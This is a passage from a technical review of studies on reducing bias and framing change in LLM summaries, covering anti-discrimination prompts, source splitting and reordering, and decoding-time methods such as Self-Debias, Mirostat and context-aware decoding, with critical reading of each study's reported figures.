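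This result is a reason for caution about the Self-Awareness Prompt, which also names the fault it is meant to prevent. It deserves more weight than the small changes in the preprint, because the models were larger and the distortion matters to readers of research. But the result concerns scientific conclusions, and a request to preserve the tone of a review might not have the same effect.

### Instructions against discrimination

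In *Discrimination by LLMs*, Huijzer and Chen (2025) worked with the Dutch employment agency UWV to test more elaborate instructions on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They started from 70 short texts, each giving arguments for and against a request, such as one for a mortgage or a visa. They varied the applicant's age, gender and background in 36 combinations and wrote every text in English and Dutch. Each text either stated the applicant's gender and background or implied them through one of four names. With six versions of the instructions, this made 151,200 prompts in which the model had to approve or refuse the request.

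The researchers measured how the probability of a "Yes" varied between groups. Besides the default prompt, they tried five instructions:

- rules stating that the answer must be the same for every group
- a reminder that a biased answer could harm someone's life and career
- the role of an expert in unbiased decisions
- the rules and the role together
- the rules and the role plus a step-by-step procedure, which first picks out the relevant facts and then decides on those facts alone

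Combining rules, role and steps worked best, reducing the gap between the most and least favoured groups by about 27% on average (for example, from 10 percentage points to a little over 7). The average reduction across the instructions was 14.6% when the text stated the applicant's gender and background and 8.9% when only a name hinted at them. An instruction to disregard someone's background is presumably easier to follow when that background is stated. All the instructions reduced the gap for GPT-4o, but the results for GPT-3.5 were mixed.

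Huijzer and Chen also had the models summarise the same texts, using 176,400 prompts. They stripped the summaries of words that revealed the applicant's group, then asked a model to decide each request from what remained. If the summaries had favoured some groups, the decisions should have differed between groups. The only significant difference was an age effect for GPT-3.5 in English, which the researchers say could be a false positive, given the number of comparisons. They therefore report the effect of the instructions only for decisions.

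Both models wrote summaries that were more neutral in tone than the original texts, which is a framing change even if it affects all groups equally. One of the summary instructions was well suited to limiting this change because it required the model to build its summary only from sentences or phrases taken directly from the source. This leaves little room for new evaluative words, and a program can check whether the model complied. The model could still select only the critical sentences, so the instruction would protect wording better than balance. The evidence lacks results for tone under this instruction, which would be more useful here than the 27%, a figure that concerns fairness between groups in a yes-or-no decision.

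### How an instruction can fail

Three other studies examine why telling a model to be unbiased may not make it so. They mainly test social bias in question answering, such as stereotypes about gender or age, so they are only indirectly relevant to summaries.

Asking a model to avoid bias relies on its ability to recognise bias. Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models*, tested this ability by showing models a short text, a question and an answer, and asking whether the answer was biased. Llama2-7B-Chat detected biased answers well, but it also labelled more than 90% of the unbiased ones as biased, so it had no sound basis for deciding what to correct.

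The researchers then added debiasing prompts to BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes. A question might describe an old man and a young man at a bus stop and ask which is forgetful. The ambiguous version gives no clue, so the right answer is "Unknown", while the other version states who forgot something. One prompt added a short phrase to draw on what the model knows about bias, and another asked for step-by-step reasoning.

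| Model and prompt | Correct when the text gives no clue | Correct when the text gives the answer | "Unknown" when the text gives the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, no debiasing | 36% | 77% | 13% |
| Mistral-7B, added phrase | 90% | 17% | 77% |
| Mistral-7B, step-by-step reasoning | 85% | 37% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, no debiasing | 79% | 89% | 7% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, added phrase | 93% | 53% | 44% |
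| GPT-3.5-Turbo, step-by-step reasoning | 98% | 71% | 27% |

With the added phrase, Mistral-7B became far better at answering "Unknown" when the text didn't give the answer, but it also answered "Unknown" to most questions where the text did. The usual bias score for the latter questions ignores "Unknown" answers, so it improved from 4.7 to 3.1 (0 is ideal) even though accuracy fell sharply. Yang and colleagues call this kind of apparent improvement "false prosperity".

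In a summary, bland wording can serve the same purpose as an "Unknown" answer. A model told to avoid framing bias might tone down a buyer's enthusiasm, and the judge would then record a change from positive to neutral. That was the most common change in the baseline summaries of reviews. Such toning down might explain why Llama-3.2-3B got worse on reviews, but this is a guess because the preprint breaks down the changes by direction only for the baselines.

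Asking a model to reconsider its answer is no safer. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) gave models sentences that mention two occupations and a pronoun, and had them choose which occupation the pronoun referred to. The bias score was the difference between how often a model chose an occupation when the pronoun was male and when it was female, averaged over all occupations. The pattern of bias changed little when the researchers turned the bare sentences into questions with instructions, with a correlation of at least 0.94 between the two formats for every model tested.

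For Llama 3 8B, the score was 27.8% without debiasing. A direct instruction lowered it to 25.8%, while two methods in which the model explained or revised its own answer raised it to 29.0% and 29.6%. The researchers also put irrelevant sentences before the question, such as a statement that all people are alive, and got 28.9%. Because irrelevant text alone can move the score by about a point, the small improvement from the direct instruction looks less impressive. Alessa and colleagues' comparison of summary prompts has no such control.

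One method did much better, cutting Llama 3 8B's score to 5.7%. It replaced the revealing terms in the question with neutral placeholders, had the model answer, and then asked again with the original terms. This suggests that changing the information a model works from can achieve more than asking it to be fair, although Mistral and Falcon largely kept their earlier pattern of bias. A reviewer's tone can't be hidden in the same way, because the summary has to convey it.

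The wording of a question also affects how much bias a model shows. *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) studies framing, meaning the wording of the prompt rather than the tone of a summary. It compares questions that express the same stereotype positively or negatively, such as "men are more rational than women" and "women are more emotional than men". On BBQ, the bias scores of eight models averaged about twice as high under negative wording. For questions about disability, Qwen2.5-3B scored 10.6 under positive wording and 45.8 under negative wording. Existing debiasing prompts lowered the average bias but did not reliably close the gap between the two wordings, and some widened it.

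The researchers' method, DeFrame, has the model consider the opposite wording of the question, draw up guidelines for a fair answer, and use them to revise its first answer. On BBQ it reduced the gap between wordings by 92% and the bias score by 93% on average, but it requires extra passes. These figures come only from the ambiguous questions, where "Unknown" is always right. A model that always answered "Unknown" would also do very well, so the BBQ results can't rule out the evasion that Yang and colleagues describe.

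For summaries, the finding about wording is more useful than the method. "Keep the original sentiment" and "do not introduce any framing bias" are similar instructions, but a model may respond to them differently. The Self-Awareness Prompt contains both, so its results can't show whether either would work better alone.

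## Splitting and reordering the source text

A developer can change the text a model reads instead of asking the model to treat every part of it equally. Alessa and colleagues tested four ways to do this. Two cut the source into thirds and have the model summarise each third separately, and two rearrange the source. All four target primacy bias, so any change in how well the summaries preserve the source's tone is a side effect.

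### Four ways of changing the source

Weighted Summaries uses a program to split the source text into thirds and send each to the model separately, so the opening cannot take up the whole summary. Each prompt asks for a summary of an approximate length in tokens: 33%, 34% and 33% of the planned total for the beginning, middle and end. The program then joins the three summaries.

In the last third of the tablet review, for example, the reviewer praises the tablet's speed and looks but also decides to return it. The ordinary summary dropped that praise. A fixed budget would have left room for it, though the model could still have omitted it.

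Partial Summaries Ensemble also has the model summarise three equal chunks independently, but the model then combines the partial summaries into one coherent text in a further call. The result should read better than three summaries joined end to end. However, the model no longer has the source when it merges them, so it cannot restore lost details. The merging prompt also doesn't specify how much of the final text should come from each partial summary, so the model can still favour the first.

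Attention-Sort Re-ordering runs a trial pass and then sorts the paragraphs using the model's attention weights, numbers inside the network that determine how strongly each earlier token influences the current step. After two rounds of this, the model summarises the rearranged text. The method cannot reorder a review written as a single paragraph.

The preprint describes the sorting inconsistently. It orders the paragraphs from least to most attended, which puts the neglected ones first, but it also describes moving the neglected ones later in the text. The direction matters because a model that favours the opening would use a neglected passage more if it came first and probably less if it came last.

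Position-Invariant Shuffle splits the text at full stops and puts the sentences in random order. The prompt tells the model that the text is out of order and asks for a full summary. Alessa and colleagues included it mainly as a diagnostic test of how much models rely on position.

Shuffling needs one model call, Weighted Summaries three and Partial Summaries Ensemble four. Splitting takes less compute than the same number of calls on the full source, since each call processes only a third of the source or a few short summaries. Attention sorting processes the full source about three times and works only with models whose attention weights are accessible.

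### Effects on balance

For Llama-3-8B on reviews, Weighted Summaries raised the average similarity to the three parts of the source from 0.843 to 0.910, the best coverage of any method for that model and kind of text. The primacy score, which the method was meant to reduce, also rose from 7.0% to 15.1%, but the baseline runs may not be comparable with the others. The five plain prompts are a safer reference, and their average of about 22% is higher than the score for Weighted Summaries.

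The table gives primacy scores for all three models, with the average of the five prompts in the first row.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B, reviews | Llama-3-8B, reviews | Phi-3-mini, reviews | Llama-3.2-3B, interviews | Llama-3-8B, interviews | Phi-3-mini, interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five prompts, average | 20.0% | 22.3% | 14.2% | 16.4% | 19.5% | 16.2% |
| Weighted Summaries | 15.4% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 9.8% | 9.0% | 7.4% |
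| Partial Summaries Ensemble | 14.8% | 15.4% | 11.5% | 14.3% | 14.1% | 11.4% |
| Attention-Sort Re-ordering | 16.8% | 17.5% | 9.9% | 14.6% | 20.7% | 14.5% |
| Position-Invariant Shuffle | 10.8% | 11.5% | 9.3% | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.7% |

Compared with the prompts, Weighted Summaries lowers the score by 21 to 32% on reviews and by 40 to 54% on interviews. Shuffling lowers it further in five of the six columns. Attention sorting helps on reviews, but on interviews its differences from the prompts are small enough to be due to chance.

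The two splitting methods score almost the same on reviews. On interviews, Partial Summaries Ensemble is 4 to 5 points worse, perhaps because the model favours the first partial summary when it merges them.

The gain in coverage is smaller when measured against the safer reference. Llama-3-8B's prompted summaries of reviews already have an average similarity of 0.889, so the length budget adds about 0.02 rather than 0.07. Even that gain may be due to length. If the planned total was the 500 tokens allowed elsewhere, each third had a budget of about 165 tokens. A third of a short review has fewer tokens than that, so a model can repeat nearly everything.

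A summary's primacy score can improve because it contains less of the opening, even if it contains hardly any more of the middle. This happened on interviews, where the length budget lowered the similarity of Llama-3-8B's summaries to the beginning from 0.890 to 0.880 and left their similarity to the middle almost unchanged (0.866, against 0.865 with the prompts).

### How much of the preference is due to position

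After a text is shuffled, only the content of its sentences indicates which ones originally came first. The preprint defines the primacy score on thirds of the original text. If the researchers used that definition here, any remaining preference for the beginning of the original text must come mostly from content.

Much of the preference for the opening remains after shuffling. In the preprint's second primacy column, apparently the same measure without the threshold, Llama-3-8B scores about 83% on reviews with the prompts and 64% after shuffling. A model with no preference would score around 50%, so over two fifths of the excess remains. For Phi-3-mini on reviews, shuffling hardly changes the figure (68% against 69%). A review's opening often contains the product's name and the verdict, which belong in a summary wherever they appear.

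This also explains why a fixed budget cannot reduce the score to zero. Even if each third of a review supplies a third of the summary, all three partial summaries are about the product that the opening introduced.

### Effects on tone

The same methods produced these rates of framing change.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B, reviews | Llama-3-8B, reviews | Phi-3-mini, reviews | Llama-3.2-3B, interviews | Llama-3-8B, interviews | Phi-3-mini, interviews |
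|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five prompts, average | 23.6% | 15.1% | 23.9% | 22.4% | 21.8% | 25.5% |
| Weighted Summaries | 20.7% | 15.1% | 22.6% | 29.4% | 26.6% | 27.8% |
| Partial Summaries Ensemble | 21.0% | 16.5% | 28.0% | 27.6% | 28.5% | 27.7% |
| Attention-Sort Re-ordering | 19.8% | 16.9% | 33.1% | 26.4% | 25.0% | 28.1% |
| Position-Invariant Shuffle | 26.6% | 21.2% | 28.2% | 30.8% | 27.0% | 28.2% |

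On reviews, Weighted Summaries gives better balance and, for every model, preserves tone at least as well as the prompts. On interviews, all four methods preserve tone less well than the prompts, by 3 to 8 points for the Llama models and by 2 to 3 points for Phi-3-mini, where the difference could be due to chance.

Shuffling harms tone the most overall. It raises Llama-3-8B's rate on reviews to 21.2%, compared with 14.5% at baseline and 15.1% with the prompts. This is probably because a sentence's tone depends on its neighbours. In the tablet review, "I still really enjoy it most of the time" softens the complaint about the connection that precedes it, but reads as plain praise when moved elsewhere. "Not easy like the cloud" refers to the extra storage, which is no longer clear once the sentences are separated. Shuffling also removes the order of the argument, so the model can't identify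 the buyer's final opinion.

Shuffling can remove more information from interviews, because it separates answers from questions and statements from speakers' names. Cutting a transcript into thirds does some of the same damage at the two cuts. The model also summarises each part without the rest of the conversation, so a heated passage may sound more negative than it did in context. These explanations fit the rates, but Alessa and colleagues did not test them.

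### Longer inputs

Alessa and colleagues used texts of at most 4,000 tokens and did not measure faithfulness. Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024) had already measured it on longer inputs in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*. They had models including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, two Llama-3.1 models and two Mixtral models summarise scientific papers, news articles and collections of documents. Average input lengths ranged from about 800 to 88,000 words. On most datasets, summaries were more faithful to the documents at the beginning and end than to those in the middle.

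The researchers measured this with MiniCheck, a model that judges whether a document supports a sentence. They compared each summary sentence with every document and kept the highest score, so that a sentence about one document would not count as unfaithful to the others. The measure is rough, since MiniCheck's balanced accuracy against human judgements on eight datasets was 63.3%, where guessing gives 50%. GPT-4o reached only 64.1%.

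Wan and colleagues then changed the order of the documents, placing the most important ones at the beginning, in the middle or at the end. GPT-4o's summaries received these faithfulness scores.

| Source | Original order | Important documents first | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sections of scientific papers | 91.3 | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| Sections of medical papers | 91.3 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
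| News articles | 92.2 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| Abstracts of related papers | 70.1 | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| Collections of 100 documents | 73.5 | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

Wan and colleagues write that summaries are generally most faithful when the documents are in their original order or the important ones come first. Their figures give little support for putting the important documents first, since putting them last scores higher in four of the five rows. The gap is less than a point in most of those rows, but 22 points for the collections of 100 documents. The researchers suggest that models concentrate on the end of very long inputs. If so, an order that works for five documents may not work for 100.

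Moving whole sections of a paper did no visible harm to faithfulness, whereas shuffling sentences harmed the tone. A section keeps most of its context when it moves. But users can't apply this method as it stands, because the researchers ranked the documents by their similarity to a human-written summary, which a user who needs a summary doesn't have.

### Merging, updating and combining

Wan and colleagues also tested four kinds of remedy with GPT-4o on five of the datasets:

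- Focus prompts tell the model to pay special attention to the top, middle or bottom documents.
- Hierarchical merging summarises each document separately, then merges the summaries in pairs or all at once.
- Incremental updating summarises the first document, then has the model revise that summary as it reads each further document.
- Combining all input orders generates a summary from every arrangement of the documents and asks the model to merge the results.

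The number of model calls follows from these procedures.

| Method | Calls for n documents | 5 documents | 10 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus prompt | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Incremental updating | n | 5 | 10 |
| Hierarchical merging, all at once | n + 1 | 6 | 11 |
| Hierarchical merging, in pairs | 2n − 1 | 9 | 19 |
| Combining all input orders | n! + 1 | 121 | 3,628,801 |

Merging and updating process each document once, so their cost grows slowly, while combining all orders processes the entire input once per order. Wan and colleagues report spending $15.2 on standard GPT-4o summaries and $97.2 on all the alternative methods together, about six times as much. That is too little to cover all 120 orders of every five-document input, so they probably used only some of them.

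Only the focus prompts helped, and only moderately. The researchers found that telling the model to focus on the top or bottom improved faithfulness there, but the effect was imprecise. On the medical papers, the prompt to focus on the top gave the best result for the middle document. The prompt to focus on the middle beat the original prompt at that position on only two datasets.

The more elaborate methods did worse than the original prompt on every dataset. With incremental updating, the model tended either to keep its existing summary, and so stay with the first document, or to switch to the newest one. On three datasets, some middle positions had no faithfulness score.

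The measure may explain part of the poor result for merging. A sentence that correctly combines facts from two documents can score badly because neither document supports all of it, and methods that merge summaries probably write more such sentences. Wan and colleagues also say they did not tune the prompts rigorously. Still, their results are a reason for caution about the preprint's gains from splitting. Those gains are in similarity to every part of the source, which is not evidence that the summaries are accurate.

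### Which article comes first

When a model summarises several articles given in an arbitrary order, a preference for the first is hard to defend. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (December 2025) measured this preference with 120 articles about abortion from American news outlets. The articles formed 40 sets of three, matched for length, each with one article supporting abortion rights, one neutral and one opposed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised every set in all six possible orders, producing 240 summaries. The model was told to write a neutral overview of 150 to 220 words that fairly represented all sides.

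Each article thus appeared equally often in each position, and only its position changed. The main measure was BERTScore, which matches the words of two texts by meaning in context. Summaries were closer to an article when it came first:

| Stance of the article | First minus second position | First minus third position | Share of variation due to position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports abortion rights | 0.038 | 0.028 | 7.2% |
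| Neutral | 0.027 | 0.028 | 7.1% |
| Opposes abortion rights | 0.024 | 0.021 | 3.8% |

All six differences were statistically significant and amounted to about half a standard deviation of the scores. The second and third positions did not differ significantly, so only the first article benefited from its position, despite the request for fairness.

Two other measures, one of shared wording and one of factual support, showed no significant effect of position. The paper attributes this to the model adopting the first article's vocabulary and line of argument without copying its sentences. That is plausible, but BERTScore does not measure whether readers would notice a slant. The test also covers only one topic and one model, and *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models generally depend less on position in question answering.

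With three articles, combining the summaries from all possible orders would take only seven calls. Randomising the order for each request would take fewer calls and stop one outlet or viewpoint from always coming first, but each summary would still lean towards whichever article came first.

### When the beginning deserves more space

A method that gives each third of the source equal space can make a summary worse when the main point comes first, as it does in most news articles. A summary of an election report, for example, might give as many words to the background in the closing paragraphs as to the result. The primacy score would still improve, because it doesn't measure how important the content is.

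Rahimi, Sajjad and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Lost After All* that much apparent position bias is harmless in this way. Earlier studies often traced content by matching short runs of words, which misses rephrased passages. Rahimi and colleagues instead used a model that processes a summary sentence and a source sentence together to determine whether they correspond. Across six datasets, they found that the five models they tested used content from all positions better than earlier work had suggested. They concluded that the remaining patterns mainly reflect sensible adaptation to document structure.

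The shuffling results support the same conclusion, since part of the preference for the opening remains when it is no longer first. However, adaptation to structure cannot justify the advantage of the first abortion article, because the order of those articles had no meaning.

Whether to correct for position therefore depends on what the order of the source means. Equal treatment is a reasonable aim for separate articles or reviews in arbitrary order, but a poor one for a single news article, where a better test would be whether the summary contains the facts that readers consider most important, wherever they appear. In a long product review, the order carries meaning, but a serious fault mentioned halfway through can matter as much as the opening verdict. For such reviews, a length budget is the easiest to justify of the four methods in the preprint.

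## Controlling word choice while the model writes

Decoding-time control changes the probabilities from which a model picks each next word, without altering the prompt or the source. Six of the fifteen summary methods that Alessa and colleagues compared work this way, and each targets primacy bias, framing change or both. Context-aware decoding, which they did not test, adjusts the same probabilities to reduce hallucination.

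### From score to probability

For every token in its vocabulary, a model computes a raw score, or logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here z_i is the score of token i. Suppose the model has written "The battery is" in a summary of the tablet review, and only three words can follow. Weighted Token Decoding multiplies the probability of negative words by 0.3, which is the same as adding log 0.3 (about −1.20) to their scores.

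| Next word | Score | Probability | Score with the weight | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| weak | 1.92 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| fine | 1.41 | 0.30 | 1.41 | 0.46 |
| removable | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.31 |

The weight applies only to "weak", but the other two words become more probable because the probabilities must add up to 1. A model that always takes the most probable word now writes "fine". The buyer had complained about the battery, so the summary would be milder than the review and false.

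A weight of 0.3 changes the choice only if the negative word was less than about 3.3 times as probable as the best alternative. If "weak" had started at 0.80 and "fine" at 0.15, "weak" would still be chosen. The method therefore mostly affects cases where a harsh word and a milder one had similar probabilities.

### Weights, vetoes and a biased second pass

Weighted Token Decoding also doubles the probability of keywords from the middle of the source, so its results don't isolate the effect of the negative words.

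Forced Balanced Coverage tracks how much of each third of the source the draft has used, measured with TF-IDF, a word count that gives more weight to words that are rare elsewhere. It multiplies the probability of words from underused parts by 1.5 until coverage of the beginning and the end differs by no more than 0.05. This stopping rule leaves out the middle, which the primacy score compares with the beginning, so the method can stop while the middle is still underused.

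Rejection Sampling checks whether the most probable token would make coverage less even. If so, the program bans that token for one step and picks another from the top five. (Elsewhere the name usually refers to discarding whole outputs.)

The Local-Explanation Guard makes the model explain its word choice every five steps, so a 200-token summary needs about 40 explanations. If an explanation contains a phrase such as "ignoring middle" or "flipping sentiment", the program rejects the token and draws another. The check can catch a fault only if the explanation describes it in words that the program recognises.

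Self-Debias Decoding comes from Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*. At each step the model computes the next-word probabilities twice, once normally and once after a prefix that encourages the unwanted behaviour, such as "The following text contains a threat". For each word w, the method takes the difference

$$\Delta(w) = p_{\text{main}}(w) - p_{\text{bias}}(w)$$

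and, where it is negative, multiplies the word's normal probability by e^{λΔ}. With λ = 10, the setting in the preprint, a word that rises from 0.30 to 0.50 under the biased prefix has Δ = −0.20, so its probability shrinks to about 14% of its former value before rescaling. A word that rises only from 0.05 to 0.08 keeps 74%. To save computation, Alessa and colleagues refreshed the biased pass only every four steps.

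Schick and colleagues argued against the seemingly simpler approach of asking directly for unbiased text. They said that the models of the time handled negation badly, and that a phrase like "The following text is not racist" leads a reader to expect something connected with racism.

They tested the method on GPT2-XL with 1,225 openings that tend to produce toxic continuations. At λ = 10, the average rate of six unwanted attributes, including threats and profanity, fell from 39.4% to 28.8%, and the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. Banning a list of 403 words lowered the rate about as much, to 27.2%, but also blocked those words where they were harmless. Raising λ to 100 lowered the rate to 17.6%. Human raters found fewer unwanted attributes overall, but they also saw a drop of about half.

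This success may not carry over to tone in summaries. Text can be recognised as a threat without checking a source, but a negative word in a summary is a fault only if the source doesn't justify it. A prefix that names negativity would penalise the same words whether the review being summarised was glowing or furious.

### Two versions of Mirostat

*Mirostat* (Basu, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2020) presents an algorithm designed to keep generated text from becoming repetitive or incoherent. The algorithm controls surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the chosen word. The user sets a target surprise τ, and the algorithm starts a running value μ at 2τ. At each step, it uses μ to decide how many of the most probable words to keep as candidates, then draws one of them at random. If the word's surprise is above τ, the algorithm lowers μ, which shortens the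 next list of candidates. If it is below τ, the algorithm raises μ, which lengthens the list.

The version in the preprint keeps this feedback but controls temperature, a number that divides all the scores before the softmax:

$$\mu_{t+1} = \mu_t - \eta\,(s_t - \mu^\star), \qquad T_t = e^{\mu_{t+1}}$$

In this rule, s_t is the surprise of the latest word, the target μ* is 2.0 and the step size η is 0.1. The preprint does not give a starting value for μ. If μ starts at 0, the temperature is 1 and leaves the scores unchanged. If the model then picks a word with a probability of 0.8, the surprise is 0.22. The rule raises μ to 0.178 and the temperature to about 1.19, which makes the next choice more random. If the next word has a probability of only 0.02, its surprise is 3.91 and the temperature falls to about 0.99.

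The change from candidate lists to temperature matters because shortening a list can only remove unlikely words, while a temperature above 1 makes them more likely. With natural logarithms, a surprise of 2.0 corresponds to a probability of about 0.14, and a model with the source in its context may usually give its next word a much higher probability than that. The original algorithm would then stop cutting the list, but the temperature version would keep adding randomness until enough unlikely words appeared.

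Temperature also never changes which word ranks first, so it has no effect on a model that always takes the most probable word, as the baseline models did. The Mirostat runs must therefore have sampled words at random, and any difference from the baseline includes the effect of that sampling. *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier findings that random sampling increases hallucination. The preprint includes no measure of hallucination in summaries.

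Neither version refers to the source. Alessa and colleagues reason that keeping unpredictability steady may stop a model from dwelling on the opening sentences. Basu and colleagues instead tested GPT-2's text for repetition, fluency, coherence and overall quality.

### Effects on tone

The preprint reports these rates of framing change.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B, reviews | Llama-3-8B, reviews | Phi-3-mini, reviews | Llama-3.2-3B, interviews | Llama-3-8B, interviews | Phi-3-mini, interviews |
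|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 14.9% | 14.5% | 34.5% | 22.1% | 21.9% | 26.2% |
| Five prompts, average | 23.6% | 15.1% | 23.9% | 22.4% | 21.8% | 25.5% |
| Weighted Token Decoding | 18.9% | 13.6% | 25.0% | 29.6% | 24.9% | 28.9% |
| Mirostat Decoding | 20.0% | 13.8% | 33.2% | 31.2% | 31.3% | 34.3% |
| Self-Debias Decoding | 22.9% | 16.0% | 28.8% | 26.0% | 25.5% | 31.3% |
| Forced Balanced Coverage | 21.0% | 15.6% | 31.5% | 26.2% | 23.8% | 29.9% |
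| Rejection Sampling | 19.8% | 14.3% | 22.7% | 23.8% | 26.8% | 28.3% |
| Local-Explanation Guard | 20.2% | 16.1% | 22.5% | 26.5% | 25.9% | 27.3% |

On interviews, all six decoding methods raise the rate for all three models. The doubtful baselines can't explain this, because the prompts give rates close to the baseline and the decoding methods give higher rates than both. Mirostat adds 8 to 9 percentage points and has the highest rate of all fifteen methods for each model.

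Weighted Token Decoding, the preprint's preferred method for reducing framing change, lowers Llama-3-8B's rate of framing change on reviews by only 0.9 percentage points, which is within sampling error. On interviews, the same model's rate rises from 21.9% to 24.9%. That increase could also be due to chance, but Llama-3.2-3B's increase of 7.5 points is too large to be.

The preprint also lists Mirostat in its conclusion as a promising way to reduce framing change. Mirostat scores better than the baseline in only two of the six columns, by 0.7 and 1.3 points, and both differences are too small to treat as improvements.

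### Can one correction suit both kinds of text?

The results may be mixed because models mostly tone down praise in reviews and negative content in news. If so, making negative words less probable would help with reviews but do harm on interviews.

The preprint's breakdown of the baseline changes allows a test. In the table below, a change from positive to neutral counts as a shift towards negative, and a change from negative to neutral counts as a shift towards positive. The last two columns show how much each method changed the total rate, in percentage points.

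| Model and text | Shifts towards negative | Shifts towards positive | Weighted Token Decoding | Rejection Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, reviews | 7.3% | 7.6% | +4.0 | +4.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, reviews | 8.0% | 6.5% | −0.9 | −0.2 |
| Phi-3-mini, reviews | 23.8% | 10.7% | −9.5 | −11.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, interviews | 10.1% | 12.0% | +7.5 | +1.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, interviews | 10.3% | 11.6% | +3.0 | +4.9 |
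| Phi-3-mini, interviews | 9.8% | 16.4% | +2.7 | +2.1 |

Weighted Token Decoding lowers the rate in the two rows where shifts towards negative are more common and raises it in the other four, which is consistent with the explanation. However, Rejection Sampling, which doesn't take tone into account, and Mirostat have the same pattern of gains and losses, so the pattern isn't good evidence that the weight on negative words is responsible. Some feature common to these runs, such as random drawing or the conditions of the baseline, could also produce it.

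The premise is also only partly true. Phi-3-mini clearly tones down praise in reviews, but the two Llama models shift in both directions about equally often. In interviews, only Phi-3-mini clearly tends to soften negative texts. A fixed weight should therefore correct some summaries but make others worse.

The weighting can also spoil summaries that had kept the right tone. A sample of mostly favourable reviews contains few negative texts to soften, while news interviews presumably contain many more. This could explain why interview summaries got worse even if the original errors were balanced. To settle the question, the researchers would need to publish the direction of the changes in tone after treatment as well as before. Applying the weight only when the source was not negative would avoid the problem in principle, but the preprint does not include such a method.

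### Effects on balance

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B, reviews | Llama-3-8B, reviews | Phi-3-mini, reviews | Llama-3.2-3B, interviews | Llama-3-8B, interviews | Phi-3-mini, interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.4% | 7.0% | 5.4% | 5.1% | 4.0% | 4.9% |
| Five prompts, average | 20.0% | 22.3% | 14.2% | 16.4% | 19.5% | 16.2% |
| Weighted Token Decoding | 17.3% | 18.4% | 9.8% | 14.4% | 18.1% | 14.4% |
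| Mirostat Decoding | 12.2% | 15.5% | 4.2% | 11.7% | 18.3% | 8.7% |
| Self-Debias Decoding | 14.3% | 18.8% | 7.1% | 17.6% | 18.2% | 11.3% |
| Forced Balanced Coverage | 17.5% | 19.5% | 7.6% | 19.0% | 18.1% | 11.8% |
| Rejection Sampling | 16.7% | 18.9% | 8.2% | 19.5% | 18.5% | 14.6% |
| Local-Explanation Guard | 17.9% | 18.9% | 9.4% | 20.1% | 18.3% | 12.4% |

Mirostat's score for Phi-3-mini on reviews is the only one below its baseline, and the difference is within sampling error. But Mirostat has the lowest score of the six methods in five of the six columns, so its advantage over the prompts is probably real. It also greatly increases framing changes on interviews. Random wording could cause both the lower scores and the framing changes, if it makes a summary resemble the opening less without making it more accurate.

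Steering coverage directly brings little benefit. Self-Debias Decoding targets tone, yet it has a lower primacy score than Forced Balanced Coverage in five columns. Weighted Summaries gives each third of the source its own length budget. It beats all six decoding methods on interviews for every model, and it is much easier to run.

### Context-aware decoding

A model can state something false about a source because it relies on what it learned in training. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, proposed context-aware decoding to counter this. The model computes the next-word probabilities with the source and again without it, and the method favours words that the source makes more likely:

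$$p_{\text{new}} \propto p_{\text{with}} \left(\frac{p_{\text{with}}}{p_{\text{without}}}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The number α sets the strength of the correction, and α = 0 gives ordinary decoding. In the researchers' example, a document lists Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but the LLaMA model still answers that the country has won two. With invented probabilities and α = 0.5, the correction works like this:

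| Answer | With the source | Without the source | Ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| Three | 0.40 | 0.10 | 4.0 | 0.60 |
| Four | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2.0 | 0.11 |

The method chooses "three" because the document made it four times as likely. "Four" is wrong but also gains slightly, because the method boosts any word that the document makes more likely.

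Shi and colleagues tested the method on summaries of news articles from two collections, CNN/DailyMail and XSum. They scored factual consistency with FactKB, a model trained for that purpose. All eight models improved on both collections. LLaMA-30B's score rose from 76.8 to 87.8 on CNN/DailyMail and from 47.7 to 66.4 on XSum.

The eight models tested are now obsolete, and six of them were not trained to follow instructions. The two that were, both versions of FLAN-T5, gained only 2.7 and 3.7 points on CNN/DailyMail, while the others gained 5.3 to 11.0. Present-day chatbots are all trained to follow instructions, so the smaller gains are the better guide to how much they would improve.

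The FLAN-T5 models also got slightly worse at questions whose documents had not been altered to contradict the known answer. The larger model's score fell from 85.5% to 82.5%. The researchers attribute this to the models having trained on the dataset these questions come from. Discounting knowledge that agrees with the source may also weaken correct answers in any model.

### Newer versions and tests

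Much of the later work tries to apply the correction only where it helps. According to the overview in *Two Views, Two Strengths* (2026), newer methods adjust the strength of the correction according to how far the two sets of probabilities differ or how confident the model is, and some switch the contrast on and off. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) aims to prevent what its subtitle calls "neutral regression".

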